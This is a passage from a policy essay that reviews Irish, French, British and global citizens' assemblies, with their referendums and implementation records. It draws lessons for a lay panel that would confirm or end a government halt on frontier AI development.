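*The death of conservative Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) uses an exit poll of 3,779 voters to study the 2018 result. The researchers gave some of these voters three statements about the Assembly, such as that randomly selected citizens had discussed abortion there, and counted how many each person judged correctly. Voters who knew more about the Assembly were more likely to vote Yes, even among people of similar age, religion, party and views on abortion. The researchers estimated that a voter with a 50% chance of voting Yes would have had about a 59% chance with one more correct answer. Trust in the Assembly made no detectable difference.

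The poll can't establish that the Assembly persuaded people. People who follow politics closely would know more about the Assembly, and the researchers couldn't adjust for political knowledge because the pollsters had put the questions about it to different voters. One of the three statements was that only supporters of repeal had sat in the Assembly. Opponents who had heard the complaints about bias would be more likely to get that one wrong, which would make the link between knowledge of the Assembly and a Yes vote look stronger than it was.

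In RTÉ's poll, 75% of voters said they had always known how they would vote, 12% had decided during the campaign and 1% had decided after the Assembly. People may underestimate what influenced them, but the Assembly probably changed few votes directly. Elkink and colleagues found that church attendance and age were the strongest predictors of how people voted, with 83% of those who went to church less than weekly voting Yes, compared with 38% of those who went at least once a week.

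Jane Suiter, one of the researchers in both studies, reports in *Lessons from Ireland's recent referendums* (2018) that close to 90% of voters felt they fully understood the issues in the marriage and abortion votes, compared with 47% in an earlier referendum on children's rights. The second figure covers only people who voted No, so the comparison is weak. O'Malley, in *Elite Bandwagoning and Withdrawal*, objects that focusing on the Assembly overlooks years of work by pro-choice activists, and that opinion had not changed in the years before the vote.

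If O'Malley is right about opinion, the Assembly may have mattered mainly to politicians. Governments had avoided the subject for decades because earlier referendums had been so bitter, and parliament and the press seem to have underestimated how far the public had moved. Polls had already found a majority for reform, but the Assembly gave politicians a detailed proposal that ordinary people had supported after hearing opposing arguments.

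### 2024: the government changes the words

A later Citizens' Assembly dealt with gender equality. The constitution still said that woman "by her life within the home" supported the state, and that the state should try to keep mothers from having to take jobs "to the neglect of their duties in the home". The Assembly wanted stronger language that obliged the government to act, according to Jurist's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024). In 2022 a parliamentary committee followed up by proposing its own wording.

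The government then proposed weaker wording. Its care amendment would have deleted the passage on women and recognised the care that family members give each other, which the state "shall strive to support" (Global Women's Strike). A second amendment would have extended the constitutional definition of the family beyond marriage to "other durable relationships", which was narrower than the committee had suggested.

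Every party in parliament except the small, socially conservative Aontú supported the changes, according to International IDEA's *Irish voters reject constitutional changes* (2024). On 8 March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment, on a turnout of 44%. The No vote on the care amendment was the highest in any Irish referendum, according to McMorrow's *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (2024). The previous record was set in 2015, when voters rejected a change to the minimum age for presidents, which had also been proposed by a body chosen partly by lot.

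One Yes campaigner later blamed the new wording for the defeat, because some civil society groups that would otherwise have campaigned for the amendments felt unable to support them (Echo Live's *Overwhelming no vote in family and care referendums*). The leader of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, promised to hold the votes again with the Assembly's wording if she became prime minister (eolas Magazine).

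Voters' own explanations fit this only in part. For its *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025), Ipsos B&A interviewed 3,557 people leaving polling stations. The most common reason for voting No in the family referendum was vague or unsatisfactory wording (27%), followed by seeing no need for change (17%). In the care referendum, 25% of No voters cited a lack of clarity or information, 16% saw no need for change and 12% objected to the wording. No voters made up a much smaller share of the survey than of the actual vote, probably because they refused more often to take part, so these reasons come from those more willing to be interviewed.

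Voters who found the text vague did not necessarily want the Assembly's version. Only 47% correctly answered that there had been an assembly on gender equality, and 39% weren't sure. The Assembly's stronger text might have kept the support of the civil society groups, but it might also have alarmed people worried about what the new duties would cost. No poll seems to have compared the two versions.

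The survey also weakens the idea that awareness of an assembly wins votes. In the family referendum, 57% of Yes voters knew about the Assembly, compared with 41% of No voters. These figures lack the adjustments that Elkink and colleagues made in 2018, but they show the same pattern even though the Yes side lost by more than two to one. People who already favour this kind of reform may take more notice of the assembly that proposed it.

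### What carries over to a halt ruling

Voters made the final decision in every Irish case, which made the assemblies' faults less dangerous. If the 99 had been far more liberal than the country in 2017, voters could have refused to remove the ban. A panel with the power to end an interim halt would have no such check unless the law provided one. A referendum on each halt would be a poor choice. In 2024, only 37% of voters rated their understanding of the issues at eight or more out of ten, after a national campaign about two short amendments. Voters in one country would also be deciding about a system that people use in many others.

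The government did not have to decide quickly either, but the ban stayed in force for the 19 months between the Assembly's first meeting and the referendum. During that time, women travelled to England for abortions or took pills bought online without medical supervision. A process this long would be far too slow to ratify an AI halt before it took effect. If the halt took effect first, a false alarm would stop development for about a year and a half. The full sequence of assembly, parliament and referendum is therefore no use for judging a particular halt.

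A citizens' assembly could work for setting the terms of a halt in advance, when no laboratory is waiting for a decision. The Eighth Amendment shows the risk of putting such terms in a constitution. Voters approved a broad sentence, the courts had to work out what it meant, and politicians took 21 years to write the ruling into law. A constitutional trigger based on AI capabilities would be worse, because the tests behind it go out of date within months. The Assembly recommended that voters give parliament the power to legislate and leave the details to ordinary law, which parliament can amend. Voters could likewise give an expert body limited power to halt dangerous AI work, while a law or regulation defined the triggers.

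Abortion also differs from AI risk as a subject. No expert body had ruled on abortion, so the Assembly never had to decide whether to believe a finding. Most of the country already had a settled view on abortion, while few people are likely to have one on how dangerous a particular AI system is. A panel on AI therefore could not count on an existing majority to support its verdict, and the Irish case offers little evidence on whether the public would accept a verdict that surprised it.

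The Irish ballots are easier to copy. Unlike the South Australian jury, the members voted separately on the principle, the replacement, the reasons and the time limits, so politicians could see which parts had broad support. A panel reviewing a halt could vote separately on whether it accepted the experts' estimate of the danger, whether that much danger justified stopping, and what the developer would have to do before restarting.

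Those restart conditions would need protection from the kind of rewriting that happened before 2024. A ministry or regulator might turn "independent testers must confirm that the safeguards work" into a duty on the developer to "strive" for outside testing. The law could require officials to publish any change to the panel's text, with reasons, and have the same members vote on it before work restarted.

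## France and the United Kingdom: climate assemblies and what governments did with them

Unlike Ireland's abortion assembly, the climate assemblies that France and the United Kingdom held in 2019 and 2020 started from an expert finding. Scientists had established that greenhouse gases were heating the planet, politicians had set targets for cutting emissions, and the citizens had to propose ways to meet those targets.

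The French and British assemblies had to decide how to meet existing climate targets, not whether the experts' findings were right. The French prime minister asked for measures that would cut emissions by at least 40% between 1990 and 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". France had already pledged the 40% under the Paris Agreement, and the members voted on measures, not on the target. The British assembly had to work out how to reach net zero emissions by 2050, which was already the law. Experts had judged how great the danger was, and politicians had decided how much of it to accept. That left the citizens to decide who should change their habits and who should pay.

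The equivalent for AI would be a panel that treats a halt as settled and decides, for example, who compensates the laboratory's customers or which safety research may continue in the meantime. Climate assemblies are therefore poor evidence on whether lay people can judge a finding, but much better evidence on what governments do with a long list of recommendations they requested.

### A convention with a promise

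In late 2018 a planned rise in the carbon tax, a lower speed limit on country roads and tax cuts for the rich set off the Yellow Vests protests. President Emmanuel Macron responded with thousands of local debates and then, in April 2019, announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), who observed the convention from inside, report in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* that he promised to send its measures "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or ministers, in return for texts that were ready to use.

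The organisers of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate generated 300,000 phone numbers, reached 11,400 people and filled 150 seats using quotas for age, sex, education, region, type of area and job. They set no quota for opinions on climate, and the members were more concerned about the environment than the public. Replacements brought the official number of participants to 159. They met for seven sessions between October 2019 and June 2020, four months longer than planned because of a national strike and then the pandemic. The cost rose from a planned €4.5 million to €6.7 million.

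The organisers assigned members at random to five groups: housing, work and production, transport, food, and consumption. Each group questioned experts and drafted proposals. Between sessions, facilitators compiled the drafts, 19 technical advisers assessed them, and six lawyers put them into legal language. The members then corrected the text at the next session.

In June they voted, by simple majority, on 150 measures in 44 blocks. They rejected only the proposal to cut the working week from 35 hours to 28. Nearly all the other blocks got at least 85%, but a lower speed limit on motorways got 60%. In a final vote, 95% of those who cast a valid ballot approved the whole report, according to the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2020).

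None of the assembly members knew whether the package would reach the target. The technical advisers had rated each block's effect on emissions from low to high, but they delivered the ratings only days before the vote and never estimated the combined effect. A panel writing conditions for restarting AI work could easily approve a list of sensible safeguards in a similar way, without anyone having estimated how much danger would remain.

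### What happened to "without filter"

A week after the final session, Macron received the members at the Élysée Palace and accepted 146 of the 149 proposals. He rejected the other three with what he called "jokers". He thought that a new preamble to the constitution would put nature above civil liberties, that a 4% tax on dividends would hurt French competitiveness, and that a lower motorway speed limit would repeat the mistake that had helped start the Yellow Vest protests.

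Macron had promised to deliver the proposals to parliament, which could have voted them down without him breaking his promise. But his ministers rewrote many of them first. The assembly's members wanted to make ecocide, the severe destruction of nature, a crime, and the government reduced it to a lesser offence, according to Natura Sciences. Before parliament began debating the climate bill, DW reported that the bill contained fewer than half the proposals. One member, an architect from Nantes, said that ministers "just picked what they wanted".

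Members of parliament then struggled to restore the original proposals. In *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, Bourdeaud and Ollivier, two activists who support such assemblies, report that the committee chair, a member of the president's majority, rejected more than a quarter of the amendments as off-topic, including some that would have brought back proposals from the convention. Terra Nova (2020), a French think tank, describes the promise as covering only the "most finished" proposals. That reading could justify leaving out a vague idea, but it is harder to see how it could justify rewriting a text that the convention's own lawyers had drafted.

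In February 2021 the convention's members came back for an eighth session to mark the government out of ten. They gave it an average of 2.5 for its prospects of reaching the emissions target. Averages by theme ran from 3.4 for housing to 4.1 for governance, according to Modern Ghana. About 20 ballots gave zero in vote after vote, regardless of what the convention's advisers had found about each measure, and Giraudet and colleagues suspect a protest. If 100 of the 119 registered members voted, leaving out 20 zeros would raise the 2.5 to about 3.1 and the governance mark to just over 5, which suggests the other members were also unimpressed.

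The government's own forecast partly supports them. It estimated that the bill would achieve between half and two thirds of the target, and the High Council on Climate, which advises the government, suggested that the real effect would be smaller. Parliament agreed on the final law on 20 July 2021, after members of the National Assembly proposed more than 7,000 amendments. Macron also abandoned the one referendum he had accepted, on adding climate protection to Article 1 of the constitution, because he could not get the parliamentary support it required.

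### A tenth, or more than 60%?

Estimates of how many of the 149 proposals France carried out range from about a tenth to over 80%. Most of the difference comes from how people count proposals that the government changed.

The carbon label shows why it is hard to count how many of the convention's proposals the government adopted. The convention wanted products to carry a label showing their climate impact. The bill made the carbon score stand out on a wider environmental label, as the members had asked. But it dropped their requirement that half the label be reserved for the score, the product's origin and the countries it had passed through, according to an advisers' table published by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021). Anyone counting has to decide whether this is the label the citizens proposed.

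In *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) found that the government had implemented 20% of the recommendations and another 51% in modified form. Bourdeaud and Ollivier give several lower figures without explaining how they reached them. The government announced in early 2021 that it had implemented 75 proposals and was working on 71 more, which adds up to every proposal Macron hadn't vetoed. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, the essay that proposed standing juries for AI, puts the figure at more than 60% without citing a source.

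| Who counted | What counted as carried out | Share of the 149 |
|---|---|---|
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | "Effectively implemented" around the time of the 2021 law (15) | 10% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | Taken up "without filter" after two years (18) | 12% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Implemented, not counting modified proposals | 20% |
| French government, early 2021 | Implemented, by its own list (75) | 50% |
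| *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* | Not explained | over 60% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Implemented, including modified proposals | 71% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | Taken up in full or in part (123) | 83% |

The activists' own figures produce the highest number in the table. They say the government ignored 26 proposals altogether, which implies it used at least part of the other 123. They count 18 proposals that survived intact, not far from the figure of about 30 given by Averchenkova's team. The argument is mostly about how to describe the many proposals that were neither ignored nor kept intact.

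The government's count of 75 is the least reliable of the explained counts, because the government was assessing its own work. Réseau Action Climat, a network of French environmental groups, found 12 measures that the government listed as partly or fully implemented but had left out of the 2021 budget bill. In another analysis, Réseau Action Climat (2020) noted that the members had asked for €200 million a year for cycling and that the budget offered less. The more careful study may not be fully independent either. The European Climate Foundation commissioned it, and Laurence Tubiana, who co-chaired the convention's governance committee, also headed that foundation, according to Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *The Citizens' Convention on Climate*. Readers can at least use the separate figures for intact and modified proposals to draw their own conclusions.

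The low figures are the right ones for judging Macron's promise, since a modified proposal has been filtered. The 71% figure is a closer measure of the convention's influence on policy, though it includes things the government might have done anyway. However, Averchenkova and colleagues found that several recommendations were new to the established political debate. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and was more responsive to detailed proposals, so the months of legal drafting probably helped.

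All these counts weigh a website that gathers local transport information the same as compulsory renovation of the worst-insulated homes. The forecast of half to two thirds of the target better summarizes the effect on the climate, though it would have been more useful if someone had made the same forecast for the citizens' original package.

### The British assembly and its reply

Six House of Commons committees, not the government, commissioned Climate Assembly UK. Its 108 members met over six weekends in early 2020, finishing online. The organisers balanced the membership by attitude to climate change as well as the usual demographic traits. The assembly's report came out on 10 September 2020, but ministers had not promised to act on it.

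In December a member of parliament asked whether the business department would publish a response before Christmas. The minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, pointed to letters the prime minister had already sent to the committees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Carbon Emissions* (2020). The following year the department submitted evidence to MPs following up the report. In BEIS's *Written evidence submitted by the Department of Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy*, officials called the findings "an addition to the Government's evidence base". They had arranged seven briefings, which more than 400 officials attended. They wrote "N/A" when asked what impact the assembly had had across their sector and more widely.

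Most of the evidence pairs the assembly's recommendations with existing policies. For example, the assembly wanted a faster switch to clean cars, and the government planned to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030. Some matches are loose. The assembly recommended banning new gas boilers from 2030 or 2035, but the department replied with a gradual move away from fossil-fuel boilers over 15 years, as people replaced theirs.

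In July 2021, the business committee noted that the government still had not responded in full and asked for a point-by-point reply, according to Wired-Gov's *Climate change*. Ministers replied to the committee on 9 September, a day short of a year after the assembly reported (UK Parliament's *Findings of the Report of Climate Assembly UK* (2021)). The committee's chair, Darren Jones, said the assembly had "done the Prime Minister's homework for him", according to The Icon's *Government responds to BEIS Committee's Climate Assembly report*.

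It is hard to find a British policy that exists because of the assembly. The assembly may still have had influence, since 400 officials heard its findings, but a government that mostly agrees with a panel can describe what it already planned to do as a response. The French minister Élisabeth Borne used the same argument when she told MPs that many of the convention's proposals "converge" with measures already taken, according to the Assemblée nationale. We could judge the power of a panel on an AI halt only if it disagreed with ministers, because its support for a halt they already intended to keep would show just as little.

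### Who shaped the options

The French convention had a governance committee of fifteen appointed people, with two seats for convention members who rotated between sessions. The committee ran the convention and chose its five themes, all of which concerned how people use energy. The convention largely did not discuss how France should produce energy, above all how much nuclear power it should have. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung published a complaint that the outcome also omitted French banks' investments in fossil fuels abroad and companies such as Total.

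Attac France, a left-wing campaign group, goes further and accuses the committee of an unspoken mission to keep only what the president could accept. That is hard to reconcile with the members' proposals for a dividend tax and a speed limit, which he had to veto in public. The members also kept the carbon tax off their agenda, although the convention was widely expected to deal with it. Attac concedes that Macron's plan largely failed.

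The lawyers who drafted the legal texts had a less visible influence. Near the end, members could reject a text that misrepresented their idea if at least 15 of them voted against it. Sixty-eight members took part, and they rejected 5 of 95 texts. The lawyers may have been faithful to the members' ideas, or the members may have struggled to spot a changed meaning in legal French. A panel on AI would face the same problem with technical conditions, where one word about how testers measure a model can decide whether it passes.

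Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the committee and advisers considerably influenced the members but left them free to choose. A critic could discount this verdict because the governance committee had given the researchers access, and one of them, Hélène Landemore, is a leading advocate of such assemblies. But the researchers also found that the convention failed to win much support among the wider public, and that its members voted against putting most of their measures to a referendum.

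In Britain, the organisers prepared options for members to weigh, and on the final weekend let them add recommendations on any aspect of the subject. Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* reports that each small group could put forward at most three ideas. An open session helps, but by then members have spent months thinking in categories that others chose. If organisers asked a panel which safeguards on a list a halted laboratory should adopt, they would be assuming that some combination was enough, so the list would need to include "none of these".

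### An assembly that meets again

The Brussels region has made its climate assembly permanent. Each round brings together 65 to 100 residents, drawn by lot, to discuss a new topic. The fourth round has about 65 members and concerns digital technology, according to *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* (Hannaert, 2026). They first met on 10 October 2026 and are to give the regional government their recommendations in February 2027. Their subjects include the environmental cost of equipment, access to online services, dependence on technology companies, and the use of data and AI. They are again asked how to manage a change, in this case how to make a digital transition fair and sustainable, and their subjects do not include stopping the development of an AI system.

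A panel of experts called the Thematic Observatory oversees the quality of the information. FARI, an AI institute that belongs to two Brussels universities, has joined it. FARI's staff will suggest witnesses and site visits, supply research, and later comment on the members' first proposals. Hannaert, who writes for FARI, says it does not want to steer the conclusions. But the same experts will help choose the evidence and review the proposals members base on it, and on a halt ruling different people should do these two jobs.

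A government can ignore a temporary assembly more easily than a permanent one. When the French convention closed, its members no longer had any official standing to ask what had become of their work. Some of them founded an association to monitor the government's response, but it had no powers. In May 2021 the MP Paula Forteza asked the government, on a citizen's behalf, about the missing proposals. Her question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2022, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021). In a standing assembly, the members of each new round can ask what ministers did with the last round's work, and residents who hear that ministers ignored it may decline the next invitation.

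This pressure becomes an obligation only if somebody writes it into the assembly's rules. The rules can require ministers to accept, change or refuse each recommendation by a deadline and give their reasons. Because the rules apply to every round, they cover recommendations that ministers turn out to dislike, whereas Macron made his promise once and then interpreted it himself. A government could still refuse recommendations under such rules, and an outsider would need to check its responses, or ministers could report a half-adopted proposal as accepted.

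### A broken promise about a halt

Macron made the convention a promise that depended on parliament. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) calls the result a cautionary tale about a state "making a promise it cannot keep". Some MPs had never accepted that he could give the convention such a role, and when Borne praised its work in the chamber, one of them shouted that democracy was in the National Assembly. A minister who promised to obey a panel on AI might likewise find that a court, a legislature or a foreign government made the final decision.

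The French members could express their anger by giving the government a low mark, and little else changed. Breaking a promise to follow a panel on an AI halt would do more damage, because other people would have acted on that promise. If the panel voted to keep a laboratory stopped and ministers let it restart, rivals that had paused because they trusted the halt would have good reason to resume, which is how cooperation collapses in a stag hunt. If the panel found a false alarm and ministers kept the halt anyway, the developer would have opened its files without benefit, and next time it would probably respond through lawyers. The French marks came only from people who had given up months of weekends, so experiments would be needed to show how far the wider public would lose faith.

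Governments are more likely to adopt part of a panel's advice than to defy it openly. If a panel allowed a restart on ten conditions, and ministers adopted six, softened three and dropped one, they could announce that they had followed 90% of its advice, while a critic could say 60%. Neither figure would be useful if the dropped condition was the one that let outside testers examine the model. Bourdeaud and Ollivier report that the French members saw their measures as a package that made sense only as a whole. Safeguards are often effective only as a package, and the law could keep the work stopped until the developer meets every condition or the panel agrees to a change.

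Most of the French proposals needed a new law or decree, so ministers could abandon one by doing nothing. But if an interim halt is already in force and the panel confirms it, ministers have to act publicly to break their word. If the panel votes to end the halt, they can break their word by doing nothing, unless the law makes the halt expire on the day of that vote.

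## The 2021 Global Assembly: citizens' deliberation across borders

The French convention could claim to speak for the people French law would bind, but a halt on frontier AI would affect people in many countries. When the United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company switched off two models for every customer in the world. Officials of only one country had taken part in the decision. If citizens are to check rulings with such effects, people in other countries have a claim to take part.

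In 2021 a group of civil society organisations tried to convene a citizens' panel for the whole world. Their Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis brought 100 people together online to discuss how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way". The organisers timed it for COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow that November.

Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023) evaluated the project in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, using 48 interviews, surveys of the members and observation of the sessions. The research centre at the University of Canberra that led the evaluation was a founding partner of the assembly, and lead author Nicole Curato chaired one of its advisory committees. The report is critical enough that these ties don't seem to have softened it much. It may even overstate how hard it was for the average member to take part, because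 the team mostly interviewed members from disadvantaged backgrounds.

### A lottery of places, then of people

No address list covers the whole world, so the organisers chose locations first. A computer program drew 100 points on the globe using a NASA database of population density, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Crowded districts were therefore more likely to be drawn than empty ones. The points fell in 49 countries and territories, with 18 each in China and India, five in the United States, four in Indonesia and three each in Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan.

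The organisers then looked for a local organisation near each point to act as a "Community Host". Each host had to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. The pool came to 675 people, so some hosts must have found more than six. A second lottery picked one candidate for each point, so that the 100 together matched the world's population by gender, age, education and opinion on climate change.

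The members closely matched the organisers' targets. Half were women, and 32 had left school before the age of 12 or never attended. When asked whether climate change was a global crisis, 32 said no, almost the same share as in the UN data that the organisers used as their target. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reports that 70% earned $10 a day or less, which is unusual for an international body.

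The selection process was weakest between the two lotteries, when hosts recruited candidates. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a candidate, but some hosts recruited friends, colleagues or relatives of people they knew. Door-to-door recruitment was often impossible during the pandemic. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to approach strangers about a political event, and one in a Latin American city thought recruiting strangers in the street was dangerous.

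This favoured people who already had links to civil society groups. Curato and her colleagues point out that in a close-knit community nearly everybody is somebody's acquaintance, and they ask whether a lottery has to be impersonal to be good. That is a reasonable question for a first experiment with no formal power, but if a panel were ruling on a halt, opponents would treat a recruited friend as a scandal. This happened in Ireland, even though the organisers had only one recruitment company to supervise. A global panel would have to check about a hundred hosts working in dozens of languages.

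### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met for 68 hours over 20 sessions between 7 October and 18 December 2021. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator and a notetaker, and all met on Saturdays at noon UTC. According to the Global Assembly's guide for facilitators, 98 people took part, two fewer than the 100 selected.

To keep members taking part, the hosts supplied tablets and microphones, kept their offices open late for members who had no internet at home, and explained the material before sessions. One host gave vitamins to a member who was sleeping very little. Each member received $600, about two months' income for someone earning $10 a day. In places with poor connections, some of that money went on equipment or a safe place to log in. In a few cases, the payment or a refund of expenses never arrived.

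Even with that help, not every member could participate fully. Most members the evaluators interviewed had connection problems, and those who dropped out of a call missed part of the discussion. A woman in South America rode 12 kilometres by motorbike to the next village for each session, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A member in a Central African conflict zone asked the translator to come to their home to avoid breaking the curfew.

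English was the common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. The translators varied widely in quality. One observer noted that members would speak for a long time and the translator would then reduce what they said to a sentence. A South Asian member who understood Hindi described a woman speaking in Hindi and the man translating for her giving a different opinion. Several members who didn't speak English felt intimidated and said that English speakers seemed to dominate the conversation.

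In mid-November the organisers asked members to compare the summit's results with their own proposals, using an automatically translated spreadsheet. An English-speaking member objected that this was unfair, because she could follow the news and others could not. The facilitator gave the group more time. This language gap would be wider in an assembly reviewing a ruling to halt AI development, since most technical writing about frontier AI is in English.

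Politeness was also an obstacle. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island but stayed silent to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. The evaluators found that members seldom disagreed openly. A panel on AI would have to discuss, with Americans and Chinese on the call, whether a company from one of their countries had behaved recklessly, so its facilitators would need to invite criticism from the start.

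### Thirty-two doubters and no doubt

A third of the members had said climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators heard no climate denial in the discussions they studied. They also heard no deep criticism of capitalism and little about adapting to a warmer climate, which matters most to the poor countries where many members lived.

One explanation is the material. A committee of nine experts chose the witnesses and shaped the information booklet, which drew mainly on reports by UN scientific bodies. The committee decided to focus on what could happen within five years, which kept more radical ideas, such as shrinking the economy, off the agenda. The arguments missing from the committee's meetings were largely the same ones missing from the members' groups, and Curato and her colleagues conjecture that the two are linked. The recruitment question may also have been at fault,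 because a person can want action on climate without calling it a crisis, and many members felt they knew too little to answer.

The way members learned gave the booklet more influence. Many described the assembly as a classroom and treated facilitators as teachers. Some facilitators read chapters aloud and then asked for opinions, and one complained that people just reworded the text. Experts mostly appeared in recorded videos, so members could seldom question them, and the evaluators mention only one session where members could question experts in person. A member from Central Africa trusted only the experts and facilitators, and did not accept what other members said.

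The members' call for a law against ecocide shows how this could affect a recommendation. On 21 October they received testimony from Jojo Mehta, who runs the Stop Ecocide Foundation, which campaigns for such a law. She was the only witness on the evaluators' list who was there to discuss ecocide. Nine days later the members approved a draft declaration. According to FDSD, a foundation for democracy and sustainable development, they wanted national and international laws that would make ecocide a global crime. The evaluators counted ecocide among the topics that members discussed most, but found that the groups had not looked closely at how such a law would work or whether it would be effective.

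The French convention had already called for the same crime to be recognised, so the idea did not depend on one video. But a panel that heard only from the experts who had ordered a halt would very likely confirm it. The panel would need to hear a witness for the ruling and one against it, and both would have to answer questions live.

### A declaration that nobody had to answer

The members approved the first version of their People's Declaration on 30 October, and the organisers presented it at COP26 two days later. The final version came on 18 December, over a month after the summit ended. It included demands to put climate education in school syllabuses and to support poorer people and countries through a gradual change of energy supply, according to the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021).

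The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had endorsed the assembly, but no government or UN body had commissioned it, and nobody had agreed beforehand on how the declaration would reach the negotiators. The evaluators point out that this left the organisers free to concentrate on running the assembly. It also meant no official owed the members a reply. A couple of the facilitators admitted they didn't know what would happen to the declaration after it was read out in Glasgow.

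The organisers wrote on their website that they wanted to influence COP26, and in other documents that they wanted to encourage members to act at home and test a new way to govern. The assembly did best on the more modest aims. It showed that such a body could meet, it attracted a fair amount of press coverage, and members reported changes in their everyday lives. The evaluators don't claim that it changed the negotiations. They advised future assemblies to look beyond the UN climate summits, partly because governments no longer necessarily take the most important climate decisions there.

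AI doesn't even have a summit with the power to halt a training run. A global panel that voted to end or confirm a halt would have to send its verdict to the government or company that imposed the halt, which may have no obligation to anyone abroad.

### The successor, and who promised what

Several of the same people went on to build a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly. A coalition for it started work in New York in September 2024, backed by Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. Patel and Wilson expected the assembly to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026, but its members discussed food and climate at that time. Researchers and campaigners had already met in Oxford to discuss which AI questions it might take up and which institutions it might try to influence, according to Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024).

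Brazil held the presidency of COP30, the November 2025 summit in Belém, and gave the project more official support than its predecessor had received. It adopted Assemblis, an online platform on which anyone can host a local assembly, for its campaign to involve the public, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *COP30* (2025). On 20 November it launched a Citizens' Track for climate, a name the AI campaign later used. The track would link local assemblies with the global one and involve more than 100,000 people in 30 countries in its first cycle.

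Iswe Foundation's press release *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (2025) claimed that citizens would have "a direct, formal role in shaping international climate policy". The specific commitment, confirmed by a COP30 official, was only that the findings would be formally presented at the UN's mid-year climate meeting in Bonn. The release mentioned no duty on any government or UN body to reply. The presidency changes hands with each summit, so Brazil could not commit its successors. Marcele Oliveira, the presidency's youth climate champion, seemed aware that the arrangement was fragile. In *A Global Citizens' Assembly could be COP30's boldest legacy*, she urged the next presidency to "keep this alive".

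The successor assembly met only after COP30, in 14 online sessions of three hours each from 17 January to 14 March 2026. The organisers drew the locations in September 2025 and chose 105 people in early January, according to *Climate and food from a global perspective*, a page from the German direct-democracy association Mehr Demokratie. The lottery slightly favoured regions that climate change threatens, after the 2021 lottery had missed the Pacific islands, Haiti and the Bahamas.

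The 105 participants agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85% support, or at least 90 votes if everybody voted. In *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026), Rich Wilson of Iswe reports that support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming moved by 29 percentage points during the sessions, including among people from livestock communities. "Nobody engineered that," he writes. That may be true, but Wilson helped to organise the assembly, and after the 2021 assembly an outsider would want to see the briefing material before deciding how much of the shift to credit to discussion. He adds that it is now up to governments whether they listen.

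The calls were supposed to feed into COP31 in Antalya in November 2026. Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026) reports that the summit ended without an overall agreement because governments could not settle on what to say about fossil fuels. They did adopt decisions on separate items. Even if the presidency had written all 22 calls into its main text, they would not have been adopted, because the text needed every government's consent and didn't get it.

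### Five seats for the United States

With 100 seats for nearly eight billion people, each seat represents almost 80 million. A country of 10 million has about a 12% chance of getting one. In 2021, Japan, with roughly 1.6% of the world's people, had about a one in five chance of getting no seat and got none, while Singapore, with 0.07%, got one. A larger assembly would help, and the organisers have talked of drawing 1,000 points, but that would require ten times as many hosts and translators.

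The advocates can fairly answer complaints about particular countries by pointing out that members represented only themselves. A fisherman from Indonesia was there because the world contains many people like him, and a Japanese pensioner can find people of her age and education on the panel even if none of them is Japanese. This works well for opinions that depend on age, income or schooling, but less well where nationality itself shapes a person's interests, as it does with a halt on AI. Companies in the United States and China hold most of the computing power used to train frontier models. A halt would hurt their investors and workers far more than it would hurt people in Chad, while an AI-run cyberattack could hurt people in Chad who never benefited from the model.

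Allocating seats in proportion to population treats everyone alike. Curato and her colleagues suggest giving more weight to those a decision affects most. Mulki Devi, a farmer from Bihar in India and a member of the 2021 assembly, argued in the Global Assembly's executive summary (2022) that those who suffer most from climate change should have a place in the decisions. With AI, people would disagree about who is most affected. An American laboratory could claim to be most affected by a halt, and a country with badly defended hospitals could claim to be most affected by lifting it.

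If a 100-member panel used the 2021 allocation and needed 75 votes to end a halt, any 26 members could keep the halt in place. The 36 Chinese and Indian members could do this by voting together, but the 23 American and Chinese members could not without other members' support.

The present American government seems unlikely to accept five seats out of a hundred. UN climate summits adopt their main decisions by consensus, so any government that attends can resist a text it dislikes. Even so, President Trump left the Paris Agreement and sent no delegation to COP31, according to Common Dreams' *'COP31 Was a Colossal Failure'*. A government that won't attend a meeting where it has something close to a veto is unlikely to let a hundred people, 95 of them foreigners, decide when an American company may resume training. But climate and AI are different subjects, and a later administration, or this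 one after a serious accident, might think differently.

China would have more members, 18, but its government would not choose or instruct them, so it may not regard the seats as its own. It could also prevent anyone from filling them. In 2021 facilitators in some authoritarian countries took legal advice on how to pay the local hosts, because official approval for such an online activity takes at least a year. Members who live under such a government might also hesitate to vote against its known position, and the other members could not tell if this had happened.

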